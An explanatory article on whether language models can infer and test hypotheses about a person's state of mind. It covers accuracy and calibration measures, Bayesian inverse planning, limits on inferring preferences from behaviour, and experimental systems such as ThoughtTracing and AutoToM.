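# Can a language model form and test theories of a person's state of mind, and how accurate could they be?

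## States of mind, hypotheses about them, and measures of accuracy

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Much of any conversation with one depends on things the user never says, such as what they already know, what they want, and whether the last answer annoyed them. People infer such things about each other using what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use those states to predict their behaviour.

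Researchers have used many methods to test language models on similar tasks, and the results are hard to compare. The same set of predictions can score 75% on one measure and 0.2 on another. Studies presented as mind reading may also measure different things, such as passing feelings, personality, or answers to a consumer survey.

### States, traits and behaviour

A state of mind, or mental state, is what a person believes, wants, intends, knows or feels at a given time. A trait is a lasting disposition, such as extraversion. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of John, a student who writes two emails asking for guidance. In the first he has been stuck for hours and is starting to panic, while in the second he has two promising ideas and wants to talk them over. John's traits are the same in both. A system that labelled him an anxious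 person after the first email would misread the second.

To measure traits, psychologists usually ask people once, with a questionnaire, how they typically think, feel and behave. They measure states by asking repeatedly, over days or weeks, how the person is right now. *On the importance of being clear about the level of analysis* describes this difference.

The distinction matters because people don't stay close to their usual selves. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite earlier work in which differences between people accounted for only 18% to 33% of the variation in momentary personality (how outgoing or nervous someone is at a given moment). The rest came from changes within the same person from one moment to the next and from measurement error.

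Harry and colleagues found nearly the same split in writing, with 26% to 28% of the variation lying between people, across 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users. That figure deserves less trust because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, filled in the questionnaires instead of the users, based on features that two different tools had extracted from each post. The two resulting sets of answers agreed fairly well on the overall shape of a post's profile (an average correlation of 0.71) but hardly at all on any single scale (0.06). Harry and colleagues argue that noise would not produce such similar splits on all 26 scales. But the scales do differ when people report on themselves, with extraversion shifting a good deal more than agreeableness, so the similarity may come from the method.

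A method can measure traits more accurately than states, even from the same material. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had 108 adults record a one-minute diary every day for two to three weeks. Six language models rated each transcript from 0 to 100 on features such as negative emotion and detachment, and the team compared the averaged ratings with what participants reported about themselves the same day (an imperfect reference, but the usual one). Ratings and reports correlated at 0.42 for differences between people's general levels, which reflect traits, and at 0.28 for how far a person was above or below their own normal level that day, which reflects passing states.

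Behaviour is another separate target. It covers whatever the person says or does next, including how they answer a survey. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each participant's answers to over 500 questions and then had it answer new questions as that participant, across 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a particular article. Behaviour has a great advantage as a target because an observer can see whether the prediction came true. But a prediction can be correct without any insight into the person. A shopkeeper can predict that a customer will buy milk on Friday because they have bought it every Friday so far. Insight may also not be enough to predict behaviour, as when a friend knows that someone wants to leave their job but has no idea when they will do it.

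### The cycle of hypothesis and revision

A mental-state hypothesis is an explicit claim about someone's state of mind that implies something about what they will say or do, and that its holder is prepared to revise. *Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) proposes building personalised systems around such hypotheses. The standard approach, user profiling, infers preferences or traits from patterns in past behaviour. Gena objects that the same behaviour can come from quite different states of mind. Hesitation might mean uncertainty, anxiety or avoidance, and a profile that records only the hesitation can't distinguish between them.

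Gena's example is a robot that helps an elderly person with their daily medication. At a routine check-in the person says nothing about the pills and hesitates slightly. A profiling system might lower its score for "adherence". The robot in the example goes through something closer to the following cycle:

1. **Propose.** It holds three hypotheses, each with a level of confidence: the person believes they have already taken the pills, they have forgotten or are unsure, or they are avoiding the subject.
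2. **Predict.** Each hypothesis should imply something different about what comes next. Gena leaves this part implicit, but it is easy to supply. Someone who believes the pills are taken will say so readily, someone unsure may go and check the box, and someone avoiding the subject will probably change it.
3. **Compare.** The robot asks, tactfully, whether the person has taken the medication today, and observes the response.
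4. **Revise.** It raises its confidence in the hypotheses that fit and lowers it in those that don't. Bayesian updating is the formal rule for doing so.

A person who is dodging the subject might also answer "yes" to end the discussion. A quick yes therefore counts against forgetting but doesn't rule out either of the other two hypotheses, so the robot needs to ask another question or check the pillbox.

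Gena writes the updated set of hypotheses as m(t+1) = U(m(t), E(t), s(t)), where m(t) is the current set, E(t) is the evidence from the latest observation, and s(t) is the system's internal state. A second rule chooses the next action from the hypotheses, the internal state and the context. Gena does not specify the update rule U, so the proposal describes a type of system rather than a particular one. The formulas do not require the system to commit to a prediction before the evidence arrives, but a hypothesis is testable only if it does. Gena also suggests judging such systems on coherence over time, plausible revisions and helpful explanations as well as predictive accuracy, though a system could do well on the first three while being wrong about the user. Gena reports no empirical validation, and an implementation is under way.

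A guess such as "you sound upset" becomes a hypothesis when the system uses it to make a prediction and revises it if the prediction fails. For example, the system might expect an apology and a shorter answer to bring the user back to the task, and change its view if that doesn't happen. A system that takes "yes, I'm upset" as confirmation, and "no, I'm fine" as a sign of denial that also confirms its guess, is not testing a hypothesis, even though it appears to be responding to evidence.

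A user model is everything a system stores or represents about the person it is talking with. Much of it may be plain facts, such as that the user lives in Leeds, is vegetarian or prefers short answers. These entries can be accurate and useful without any inference about the person's mind. Correcting an entry when the user objects is not the full cycle of forming and testing a hypothesis either, because the user has supplied the correction. "Prefers short answers" becomes a mental-state hypothesis only if the system asks why (impatience, expertise, reading on a phone) and tests those explanations against the user's later behaviour.

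Long before language models existed, developmental psychologists proposed that children learn about minds much as scientists learn about the world, by forming, testing and revising theories. They call this view theory-theory. Meltzoff and Gopnik (2013), in *Learning about the mind from evidence*, illustrate it with experiments on blindfolds. Twelve-month-old infants will follow the "gaze" of a blindfolded adult, as if the adult could see. Infants who had first spent a few minutes with the blindfold blocking their own view stopped making this mistake, while infants who had played with a cloth that had a window in it continued to make it. Experience might only have sped up a change that would have happened anyway, so the experimenters gave 18-month-olds a trick blindfold that looks opaque but is transparent from the inside. These infants then treated a blindfolded adult as able to see, contrary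 to what children of that age normally assume.

Other psychologists hold that the essentials of mind-reading are present from the start, or that people project their own experience onto others without inferring anything from evidence. The infants in these studies did generalise from themselves, and Meltzoff and Gopnik propose that infants start by assuming others are "like me". But the experiments also show that evidence changes what infants then attribute to others.

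### How researchers score the guesses

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of guesses that are right. It means little unless it is compared with the rate that a guesser with no insight would reach. Suppose a model must label each message as calm, annoyed, anxious or sad. Picking at random gives a hit rate of 25%. But if users are calm in 70 messages out of 100, a program that always answers "calm" gets 70%, and a model that gets 72% has achieved only about 7% of the possible improvement over that program.

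Many states and traits are scored on a scale, where a guess can be nearly right. The natural measure of accuracy is then the average error, which is the average distance between the guesses and the true scores. Some studies convert it into a closeness score by dividing it by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. Both measures can make a model look much more accurate than it is. For example, suppose four people score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a model guesses 5 for all of them. Its errors are 3, 1, 1 and 3, which average 2, so its closeness score is 80% even though it can't tell any of the four people apart.

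Correlation catches this. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the people with higher guesses are also the people with higher scores. What it ignores is the level: add 2 to every guess and the correlation stays the same. The concordance correlation coefficient, which *Beyond Text* (2026) uses to score a model's ratings of emotion in dialogue, penalises wrong levels as well. Its formula is

2 × covariance ÷ (variance of the guesses + variance of the true scores + squared difference between their averages),

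where the covariance measures how far guesses and scores move together. It reaches 1 only if every guess is exactly right. The table applies all these measures to the same four people.

| Guesses for people who score 2, 4, 6, 8 | Average error | Closeness | Correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 80% | undefined, usually counted as 0 | 0 |
| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2 | 80% | 1 | 0.71 |
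| 4.4, 4.8, 5.2, 5.6 | 1.6 | 84% | 1 | 0.38 |

The second set of guesses has the same average error as the first but ranks everyone correctly. The third also ranks everyone correctly and is closer on average, but its guesses are too close to the middle, so the person at 2 and the person at 8 both look unremarkable. Which fault matters depends on the use. A tutor choosing whom to help first needs the right order, but an assistant deciding whether its one user is in distress needs an accurate estimate of that person's level.

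The study by Peng and colleagues found the same split in real results. The model's answers had a closeness score of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for answers drawn at random and 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person. If people's true answers were spread evenly along the scale, always picking the middle would score 0.75. The correlation between the model's answers and the real participants' answers was about 0.20. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the model would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23.

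Their correlation is computed across people, one question at a time. An earlier project, which built digital copies of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, reported much higher correlations, but computed them across questions, one person at a time. That test is far easier. Nearly everyone prefers a holiday to a dental appointment, and predictions based on such shared preferences will correlate well with any given person's answers without using any information specific to that person. Measuring differentiation, meaning how well a set of predictions tells people apart, requires comparing across people.

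Personality guesses have the same problem. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had several older models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, working from the users' posts. On openness, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution. The posts helped GPT-4 a little, since its error without them was 0.58, but two much smaller models, Gemma and Llama 3.1, got down to 0.47 without any posts. These users were unusually open, with a median score of 4.25, so guessing high produces a low average error. GPT-4 was off by only about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, but by about 1.1 for the least open quarter.

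Error and correlation can rank models in opposite orders. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' emotion ratings of English sentences with those of human readers. Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error (0.41 on a five-point scale) but the weakest correlation on how pleasant a sentence feels (0.49), because its ratings cluster near the mean. GPT-5.4-mini had a larger error (0.51) and the strongest correlation (0.67).

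A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence and 60 of another 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 20 points and 0, and the error is 10 points. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that picks at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

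Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on trivia, reading, logic and similar tasks, and found average confidence of 88% but accuracy of 79%. The gap was widest on hard questions. When the models guessed a person's age at death to within a year, knowing only the person's sex and current age, they reported 34% confidence, but the real probability of being right was under 10%. Guessing someone's private state of mind from a few lines of text is likely to be similarly hard.

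*Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) reports that six open models judging emotions assigned their answers average probabilities of 92% to 99.8% but were right 71% to 84% of the time. When asked to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, several of the models were underconfident. A model's confidence can therefore differ depending on whether it is measured by the probabilities it assigns or the ratings it states.

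An average gap of this kind would do little harm if the model were more confident when it was right, since a user could learn to adjust for the gap. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether this was true of six models guessing the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the guess was correct or tended to be higher when the guess was wrong.

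## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a mind

A model that reports 80% confidence that a user is annoyed needs a way to get that number from what the user wrote. Gena's proposal for a medication robot doesn't specify how to do this. Inverse planning, which cognitive scientists developed to explain how people interpret each other's actions, provides a rule. Applying it also shows that behaviour can't always reveal a person's state of mind, because some rival hypotheses fit everything the person does equally well.

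### Inverse planning

Planning runs from mental states to actions. Someone who wants coffee and believes the café is open walks to the café. Inverse planning runs the other way: the observer sees the walk and asks which beliefs and goals would have made it likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a calculation about goals. For states of mind in general it becomes

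P(h | b, c) ∝ P(b | h, c) × P(h | c)

or, in words, posterior ∝ likelihood × prior. The symbols have these meanings:

- h is one hypothesis about the person's state of mind, b is the observed behaviour, and c is the context, including what the person could see and do.
- P(h | c), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the behaviour.
- P(b | h, c), the likelihood, is the probability of that behaviour if the hypothesis were true.
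- P(h | b, c), the posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis after the behaviour.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies likelihood by prior for every hypothesis, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 1.

To calculate the likelihoods, the observer needs a theory of how people act on what they want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum assume that people are roughly rational. Their simulated agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where value measures how well the action serves the goal and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. If one action is worth 2 units more than another, an agent with β = 1 picks it about seven times as often, and an agent with β = 0 picks both equally often.

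In a test of the rule using mazes, sixteen people watched a dot move around a wall towards one of three marked goals, and rated at several points how likely each goal was. As long as the dot's path was the shortest route to two of the goals, A and B, people rated those two about equally. One step past the wall towards A or B was enough for people to judge which of the two the dot was heading for. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went around the wall, people rated B lower early on, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap.

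The best version of the program, which allowed the goal to change along the way, correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings. A crude rule that used only the latest move reached 0.96, so most of these mazes can't have been very demanding. The correlation measures only how well the program agreed with human observers. The dots had no goals, so nobody could check whether either was right.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended the method to beliefs. In one animation, a student looking for lunch walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner of a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that the student most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears. The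 program, which weighed combinations of preferences and initial beliefs from a prepared list, reached the same conclusion. Across 73 scenarios, its answers correlated with people's at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

When the researchers assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation for beliefs fell to about zero. The correlation for desires also fell, to 0.72, because what the student does depends on both desires and beliefs. Walking round the building is worthwhile if the chance of finding the Mexican truck, multiplied by how much more the student would enjoy its food, outweighs the effort of the walk. A student who badly wants Mexican food but thinks the truck is probably not there can therefore make the same trip as one who only mildly prefers it but is nearly sure the truck is there.

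### Updating on two messages

Suppose a user writes "just give me the code". An assistant considers two hypotheses, that the user is in a hurry and that the user is an expert who needs no explanation, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. If a hurried user would write this with probability 0.6 and an expert with probability 0.3, multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for hurry and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for expertise. Dividing each by their total of 0.45 gives updated probabilities of 0.67 for hurry and 0.33 for expertise.

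The assistant can now estimate how likely the user is to ask what a basic option does. If a hurried user would ask this with probability 0.3 and an expert with probability 0.05, the overall probability is 0.67 × 0.3 + 0.33 × 0.05, or about 0.22. The user then asks this question.

| | In a hurry | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of "just give me the code" | 0.6 | 0.3 |
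| Probability after the first message | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of asking about a basic option | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Probability after the second message | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. The first message favours hurry by 2 to 1 and the second by 6 to 1, so together they favour it by 12 to 1. The second message is stronger evidence even though neither kind of user was likely to write it.

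The result is also only as accurate as the likelihoods, which are invented here. An expert in one programming language may well ask basic questions about another. If the true likelihood for experts is 0.2 instead of 0.05, the final probability that the person is in a hurry drops from 0.92 to 0.75.

### Ties that more evidence cannot break

A third hypothesis is that the user is annoyed with the assistant. The starting probabilities are now 0.4 for hurry, 0.1 for annoyance and 0.5 for expertise, and we assume that an annoyed user is exactly as likely as a hurried one to write each of the two messages. After both messages, the probabilities are 0.74, 0.18 and 0.08. Hurry is still four times as probable as annoyance, as it was before the messages.

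If every later message is also equally likely under hurry and annoyance, and continues to count against expertise, the probability of hurry approaches 0.8 and that of annoyance approaches 0.2. An assistant that then reports 80% confidence in hurry rather than annoyance is repeating the 4-to-1 ratio it assumed at the start.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a simple proof that a record of a person's behaviour may not be enough to tell which action they would prefer. Suppose two possible worlds produce identical records, but the person would prefer a different action in each. Any method of choosing an action from the record behaves the same way in both worlds, so its chances of being right in each can't add up to more than 1. It must therefore be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however long the record is.

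*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that exact ties of this kind can arise between a biased person and an unbiased one. Its simulated user repeatedly picks from several options and learns from the results. Suppose this user notices only half of all successes. An option that works 80% of the time then seems to work 40% of the time, and the user treats it exactly as an unbiased user would treat an option that really works 40% of the time.

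An observer who sees the choices but not the results can't tell these two users apart. Classifiers that Biechy and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 800 choices stayed at 50% accuracy, but a simulated observer who also saw the results could distinguish the users. A chat assistant often has access only to the choices, such as a user giving up on a suggestion, and not to how well the suggestion had worked.

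Everyday preferences raise a similar problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a choice between two answers as

log odds of choosing the first = default + attention × difference in value

where the default covers habits and first impressions, and attention measures how much of the real difference gets through to the person. Suppose a user picks the more detailed of two answers 60% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of about 0.4. The user may read both carefully and value the detail slightly (1 × 0.4), or skim them and value it a great deal (0.1 × 4). A third possibility is that the user doesn't care and has a habit of picking the longer one (a default of 0.4). Xing proves that neither more choices nor a more flexible statistical model can decide between such explanations without some outside restriction on them.

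The calculation can also go wrong because the true hypothesis is missing. Suppose the user is a student who wants to hand in the code as homework, and that such a student would write the two messages with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. If homework, hurry and expertise each start at one third, homework ends up at 0.73 and hurry at 0.24. But an assistant that leaves out homework in effect gives it a prior of 0, and its probability stays at 0 whatever the user writes. The assistant then gives hurry a probability of 0.92, because the rule divides probability only among the hypotheses on the list.

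In the last experiment of the maze study by Baker and colleagues, for example, people watched an agent take detours through the same spot and then predicted its route from a new starting point. The predictions of a program that could represent stops along the way correlated with theirs at 0.96. The program that had done best in the earlier mazes could represent a change of destination but not a planned stop, and the predictions of an adapted version correlated at only 0.54.

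Researchers used to write the list of hypotheses by hand. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to propose them instead, which widens the range but doesn't guarantee that it includes the correct hypothesis. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to propose hypotheses and has the same limitation, because its calculation treats the model's few proposals as the only possibilities.

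A longer list of goals creates a problem, because a complicated goal can always fit a path better than a simple one by adding a stop for every twist. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum point out that infinitely many goals can explain any behaviour, and their program therefore gives complicated goals a lower prior probability. This preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, might seem to break ties too.

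### Separating what people want from how they err

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to work out what the person wants. They describe a person by two components. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and contains all of the person's reasoning, ignorance and bias. Together they produce the policy, π, which is what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. The observer has to work back from π to p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π completely, so no further observation could help.

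Even then, any reward function is possible, because it can be combined with a planner that ignores it and produces π. The possibilities can differ widely. For example, suppose a user faces three choices and takes the faster option each time, and the rejected option always has a value of 0.

| Choice | The user picks | Value if the user wants to finish quickly | Value if the user wants to take as long as possible |
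|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone, or with an explanation | Code alone | +3 | −3 |
| Full solution, or a hint | Full solution | +5 | −5 |
| Stop, or carry on | Stop | +1 | −1 |

A user who wants to finish quickly and always picks the higher-value option would make these three choices, and so would a user who wants to take as long as possible and always picks the lower-value option. The two users would also make the same choice in every other situation they could face. Let −p be a planner that reverses the sign of all values before passing them to p. Giving −p the reversed reward function −R restores the original values, so it produces the same policy as p does with R.

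A milder, more realistic version of the second user is a student who wants to learn to program but gives in whenever a full solution is offered. This student makes the same three choices as the user in a hurry, but a hint might serve them better.

Occam's razor doesn't exclude the reversed pair, because two minus signs barely lengthen a description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description, and some stranger accounts are even simpler by that measure. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. In another, the person wants, in every situation, to do exactly what they do. Both need little more than a record of the behaviour, whereas a realistic account must also specify the person's biases and how strong each one is.

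Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that realistic accounts are longer can be challenged, because it is a conjecture supported by informal arguments and because program length depends on the programming language. In some contrived language, the realistic account would be the shortest. But the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture and only requires a language that can express a double negative briefly.

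Opposite desires can also lead a sensible person to the same action if they are paired with different beliefs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the winning cards. An observer who sees only the call can't tell which motive she has, though her reasoning would show it.

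The two accounts in a reversed pair predict the person's behaviour equally well, so accurate predictions can't show which account is right. A system could predict everything a user does and still believe the user wants the opposite of what they really want. This error is harmless while the system only makes predictions, but it matters a great deal once the system tries to help.

### What assumptions, questions and interventions add

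People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. In the rule for inverse planning, these assumptions enter through the priors and the likelihoods. They are why the user who wants to take as long as possible seems absurd. A language model has probably absorbed many of these assumptions, since people write so much about why others acted as they did.

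Shared assumptions often help us choose between theories that explain the same behaviour equally well, but they can mislead when a person doesn't fit them. Suppose a program assumes that users are roughly rational, and therefore treats each request for a full solution as three times as likely from someone who wants to finish quickly as from someone who wants to learn. If the two motives start out equally likely, ten requests bring the odds to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of wanting to finish quickly. If the user is really the student who wants to learn but keeps giving in, the program will be almost certain of the wrong motive, and each further request will make it more certain. Its assumption allows for random slips, but not for someone who keeps making the same mistake.

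The food-truck study by Baker and colleagues avoided this difficulty by leaving out the five of its 78 scenarios in which the student's behaviour didn't fit a rational agent, but an assistant can't leave out users who behave irrationally. People also don't all share the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

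An observer who assumes less about how a person chooses is less likely to be wrong but can infer less about what the person wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines a person who is still learning to act well. An observer who assumes only that the person's choices improve enough over time can infer which action the person prefers in each situation but not, in general, how they rank the alternatives. The observer can infer more by assuming that choices follow the exp(β × value) rule, but people with limited time and knowledge do not know the exact value of every action, as that rule requires.

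Asking a question can help distinguish between rival hypotheses if they lead to different answers. In the earlier example, the odds of hurry to annoyance were stuck at 4 to 1. Suppose the assistant asks whether its answers have been unhelpful, and that an annoyed user would say yes with probability 0.6 and a hurried one with probability 0.1. A yes changes the odds to 4 × 0.1 against 1 × 0.6, or 2 to 3, making annoyance more probable. But if annoyed users are polite and also say yes with probability only 0.1, either answer leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

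What an observer can learn by asking someone thus depends on how honest the person is and how well they know themselves. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, an answer is another action, and the observer needs a theory of how people answer to interpret it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* likewise treats a stated preference as distinguishing its two worlds only if the statement is reliable. The program that gave odds of 59,000 to 1 for its conclusion about its user would also have to give a sincere "I want to learn" enormous weight before that conclusion changed.

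Evidence about a person's state of mind can also come from things other than their choices and statements, such as how long they take to respond. Xing analysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice revealed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was than the other (0.0001 bits of information). Response time revealed more (0.035 bits), because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. That is still very little information per trial, and comparing angles is much simpler than deciding what one wants.

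Emotional reactions can help too. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues found that observers could work out what a character had wanted by seeing the character's reactions. When the character witnessed an outcome but did not cause it, observers' ability to work out what the character had believed depended on whether they saw the reaction only to the actual outcome or also to the outcome the character had expected.

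An intervention changes the situation so that hypotheses that have agreed so far make different predictions. Biechy and colleagues simulated an intervention to detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount results that contradict what one already believes. The observer repeatedly makes the option the user favours fail. An unbiased user soon abandons it, while a biased user discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two types almost completely.

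The observer learns nothing from the same test about the user who misses half of all successes, because that user perceives forced failures as correctly as anyone else. Biechy and colleagues also consider 16 forced failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and say that systems should never fabricate outcomes. In conversation, an assistant could run a gentler test by supplying the code with a two-line explanation and seeing whether the user asks about it. Someone who wants to learn is more likely to ask.

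No intervention can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour in every situation. Showing Alice that Bob has a losing hand before she decides whether to call would distinguish between wanting the money and wanting Bob to win, since she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted Bob to win. But she would also call if she wanted Bob to win and reliably did the opposite of what would achieve it. We can rule out that explanation only by making an assumption about how people behave.

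## Experiments with programs that weigh several hypotheses

Baker and colleagues wrote the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods for their mazes and food trucks by hand, which is manageable when a setting contains only a few walls and three kinds of food. Since 2025, several research groups have used language models to supply the hypotheses and probabilities instead, so that a program can run the same calculation on a story or on a record of someone moving around a kitchen.

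### Keeping four guesses at once

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, introduced ThoughtTracing, a program that follows one character through a text and keeps four hypotheses about what that character is thinking. It requires no extra training, because an existing language model carries out most of the steps in response to prompts:

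1. The model separates what the character does or says from facts about the scene, and works out which facts the character could have noticed.
2. It writes four hypotheses in plain English, each with a starting weight of 1/4.
3. As the text moves on, it rewrites each hypothesis to take account of what has just happened.
4. Whenever the character acts, it judges how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, choosing from six labels that run from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program converts the labels into weights that add up to 1.
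5. If one or two hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set of four from the old set, in proportion to the weights. If the four have become nearly identical, the model paraphrases them.
6. The model summarises the weighted hypotheses for each step. The program adds the summaries to the text, and a language model then answers questions about it.

The redrawing comes from sequential Monte Carlo, a standard method for tracking something hidden that changes over time. Redrawing concentrates effort on the more likely hypotheses but can drop the correct one. Suppose the four hypotheses get likelihoods of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing each by their total of 2.2 gives weights of about 0.41, 0.41, 0.14 and 0.05. In a draw of four, the least likely hypothesis has about a one-in-six chance of being picked at least once. When that hypothesis is the correct one and isn't picked,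 the program recovers it only if the model happens to write it again later.

ThoughtTracing also shows the model each new action before the model rewrites the hypotheses, so a hypothesis can get credit for explaining an action that it was written to explain. In an example from Kim and colleagues, David opens a cabinet, and the program infers that he thought it might contain the object he wanted. This hypothesis fits the action perfectly but is little help in predicting what he will do next. Sequential Monte Carlo normally corrects for this by adjusting each hypothesis's weight for how likely the program was to propose it. ThoughtTracing omits the correction because most commercial language models don't provide the probabilities it requires.

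### Predicting the action before seeing it

In the program that Gelpí and colleagues built, the language model proposes hypotheses and estimates, for each one, how likely the person is to take each available action. The program makes these estimates before it receives the person's actual action, then uses that action to update the probability of each hypothesis.

One experiment used a version of the food-truck problem set in connected rooms with Chinese, Japanese and Mexican restaurants. The agent starts where it can see only the Chinese restaurant, which is open. It walks through a second room to a third, where it can see whether the Japanese restaurant is open, and then goes back and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the natural explanation is that the agent wanted Japanese food most and preferred Chinese to Mexican as a second choice.

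GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses, including this one, and each started at 5%. By the end of the route, the program had raised the natural explanation to 48.4%. When GPT-4o estimated the probabilities directly from the same information, it gave the explanation 1.2%, below the initial 5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 11.9%. Two more elaborate prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, instead raised the probability that the agent liked Chinese food best. That hypothesis fits where the agent ended up but doesn't explain the detour.

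The program also responded correctly when the facts changed. If the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent walked away from it anyway, the program assigned the same explanation a probability of only 0.3%. It assigned 41.8% to three hypotheses under which the agent had no strong preference.

A second experiment used ten routes and seven language models, and compared the results with those of a hand-coded exact Bayesian program. The correlation was 0.94 when GPT-4o supplied the likelihoods and at least 0.55 with every other model. It was statistically significant for only three models when they did the final multiplication themselves, and for none when they received only the situation and the list of hypotheses. Much of the improvement for small models therefore came from leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code.

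The last experiment was closer to everyday life. Carol is planning a surprise party and wants to work out what food her colleague Alice likes by watching what she eats on four occasions. On three of them, something such as illness or a limited menu keeps Alice from having what she wants. The program assigned a probability of 37.1% to two of her true preferences, Thai and Indian food, while GPT-4o alone assigned them 4.7% and put 62.2% on plain or comfort food. The program did better because it estimated that someone who loves Thai food would order much the same as anyone else when ill. But another language model played Alice, and four meals are a very small test.

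### Choosing which mental states to include

A list of food preferences is suitable for modeling someone choosing a restaurant, but in other situations what the person saw, or what they think someone else believes, may matter most. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a program that decides which mental states to include in its model of a person.

AutoToM starts with as few mental states as the question requires and considers only the latest event. A language model proposes several possibilities for each mental state, such as "she saw the damage" and "she didn't", and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The program combines these into an answer and then scores its own model of the person:

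utility = −entropy − α × number of hidden mental states

Entropy measures uncertainty. With two possible answers, it is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 0.693 when both are equally likely. α is a small penalty for complexity. If the utility is below a threshold, the program adds whichever mental state raises the utility most. If none raises it enough, the program goes back one event and tries again.

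In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its initial model includes the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes, and gives each answer a 50% probability. The utility is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693, so the program adds her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't knowingly use damaged roses, so her behaviour now counts as evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

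That threshold is easy to reach. With the same complexity penalty, the program would stop once either answer reached a probability of about 64%. The score also rises with certainty whether or not the answer is right, so a model of the person that gives a confident but wrong answer can end the search. The AutoToM team reports that the program sometimes overlooks a relevant mental state, and that the language model can misjudge likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar.

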